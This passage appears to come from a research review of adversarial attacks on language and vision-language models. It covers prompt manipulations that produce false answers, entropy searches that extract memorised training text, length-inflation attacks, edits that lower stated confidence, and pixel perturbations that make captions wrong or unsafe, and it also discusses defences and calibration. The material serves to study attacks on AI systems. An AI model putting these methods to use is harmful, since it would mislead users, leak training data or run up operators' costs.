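Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers may also raise uncertainty. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, on factual questions. Manipulating the prompts cut GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy to as little as 14.7%. One kind of manipulation consistently produced the highest uncertainty, so a user who monitored uncertainty might have noticed it.

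A search can also target entropy directly. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that Llama 2 went through long stretches of high entropy before reproducing memorised training text, and then searched for inputs that would cause such stretches. Maximising the average entropy across the whole input exposed more memorised text than maximising it only at the end.

High entropy could also make a model write for longer, which costs its operator money. *Chatter Attack* (2026) derives an exact relation between the entropy H and the probability h that the next token ends the answer:

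ln h = Δ − H

Here Δ is the end token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits. The relation follows from the softmax. The entropy equals ln Σ exp(zᵢ) minus that average, and ln h equals the end token's logit minus ln Σ exp(zᵢ). Adding the two cancels ln Σ exp(zᵢ) and leaves Δ.

If Δ is −2 and the entropy is 1, the chance of stopping is e⁻³, or 5%, and at that rate the answer would continue for about 20 more tokens. If the entropy is 3 and Δ is the same, the chance is 0.7%, and the answer would continue for about 148. But an attack that raises the entropy usually changes Δ too. In the middle of a sentence, where the end token has almost no chance, a more even distribution would raise the probability of stopping.

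### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu looked for altered prompts x′ that lower the model's stated confidence C:

minimise C(x′) subject to similarity(x, x′) > 0.8

A separate network measures the similarity between sentences. Two of the attacks first remove each word in turn to find which words affect the confidence most, then edit those words. One of these substitutes synonyms, and the other also makes spelling changes. Two simpler attacks try random edits. One makes typing errors, and the other substitutes, swaps or deletes words.

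The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. The models had to state their confidence under four prompt styles, ranging from prompts that asked for a bare answer to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Models | Edits to the question | Average fall in confidence | Questions with a fall | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
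|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Substitutions, swaps and deletions | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Substitutions, swaps and deletions | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | Substitutions, swaps and deletions | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

The attacks changed answers more easily than they lowered confidence. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because a similarity above 0.8 does not guarantee that two texts mean the same thing. Deleting "not" from a long question would hardly lower the similarity but would reverse its meaning.

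Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers, but this maximum comes from very few questions. The percentages imply that Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning answered only 7 of 200 questions about misconceptions correctly before the attack. Random guessing among the four options would have got about 50 right, so the set-up was probably faulty.

Another attack used an evolutionary search to choose a fixed string of words to add to the system prompt, where it would affect every later question. The string lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points on average, compared with 0.3 for random words about uncertainty. GPT-3.5's confidence fell by 1.6 points with the chosen string and 0.8 with random words. The largest fall, 29.5 points, was again for Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step about misconceptions.

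Stated confidence was hard to lower partly because it barely depended on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words in order of importance, average confidence changed by less than 15 points even after most of the question was gone. On film reviews that other researchers had altered to mislead language models, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%, so it gave little warning of mistakes.

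The defences helped little. Filters for improbable or suspicious text missed most of the successful attacks. Two other defences changed the stated confidence they were meant to protect, even on ordinary prompts. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it did so on 34% to 92% of these prompts, depending on the questions and the prompt style. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, did so on at least 71.5%.

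### Lower confidence and better calibration

An attack that lowers a model's confidence can appear to improve its calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but its stated confidence is always 90%, so its calibration error is 0.30. If an attack lowers every stated confidence to 75% without changing any answers, the error falls to 0.15, but the user is no better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the attack lowers confidence to 40%, the error rises to 0.20.

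Obadinma and Zhu found that Llama-3-70B's calibration error fell from 0.300 to 0.187 after an attack in one test but rose in others. They attribute the falls to overconfidence before the attack. GPT-4o's calibration error rose in most cases.

Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, use a similar effect deliberately. They ask harmless questions in altered forms, borrowed from research on getting round safety training, and measure how much the sampled answers disagree. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, concentrates too much probability on one answer. In their model of this process, the probability of an answer is proportional to

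original probability × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β means more aggressive training. Suppose the original probabilities of two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward for the first is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the first answer's probability becomes 0.92. With β = 1, it is 0.80. If the model's accuracy is 70%, the second figure is better calibrated. Biéchy and colleagues argue that the altered prompts act like a larger β.

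The experiments covered GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary model from 2026, and three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Compared with asking the unaltered question repeatedly, the best kind of alteration reduced calibration error by 15.8% on average, while the best existing method reduced it by 3.1%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, improved by only 4.8%. This score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so part of the gain in calibration may come from lower confidence overall. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the model is already overconfident.

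### Altered images for models that read both

Many language models also accept images. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text. The attacker can therefore return to small pixel changes and ordinary gradients, even though the output is text. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) reports that early attacks applied the fast gradient sign method and PGD to models that caption images or answer questions about them.

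An attacker may need access only to the model's image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses full access to the encoder, but not to the language model, to create a small perturbation that makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. Developers often reuse open encoders, so one perturbation could work against several products. *VEAttack* also attacks only the encoder, by making its output for the altered image as different as possible from its output for the original. The attacker needs no labels and doesn't have to repeat the work for each task. *MADA-Attack* uses text to guide the search for a single perturbation that works across many images.

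Attackers who don't know the encoder usually optimise the perturbation on several surrogates at once. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), this typically takes hundreds of steps, possibly because the search starts from random noise unrelated to the source image or the target. These perturbations also have protective uses, such as making CAPTCHAs harder for machines, hiding faces from recognition systems and discouraging unauthorised training on people's pictures.

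He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, search for images that make the language model uncertain, without needing a correct caption. They generate a caption for the unaltered image, find the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and use PGD with a budget of 8/255 to raise the entropy at those positions.

Maximising entropy in a two-class image classifier tends to stop at the decision boundary, but in generated text a tie at one token can change everything after it, because the model continues from whichever token it outputs. Small chances of changing each token also add up. An attack with an independent 5% chance of changing each of 50 tokens would change at least one of them 92% of the time.

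He and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only about 2% of the captions remained both correct and safe. Between 34.9% and 49.4% contained unsafe material, such as violence, according to an automated check by GPT-4o. Raising entropy at only the top 20% of tokens damaged the captions more than an earlier attack that raised it at all of them. Both attacks had the same pixel budget, so the advantage came from concentrating on the tokens where the caption could most easily change.

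To separate the effect of the image from that of the words already written, researchers kept the opening of the altered caption and either restored the original image or removed the image entirely. Restoring the original reduced the share of unsafe output, and removing the image reduced it further, but the share was still higher than for unattacked captions, so the opening text itself caused some of the unsafe output.

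The perturbations transferred only partly to other models. They lowered a standard caption-quality score by 0.96 to 0.98 on the model used to make them, but by 0.24 to 0.32 on the other two. All three are open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion weights, so these results don't show how well the attack would work on a much larger proprietary model.
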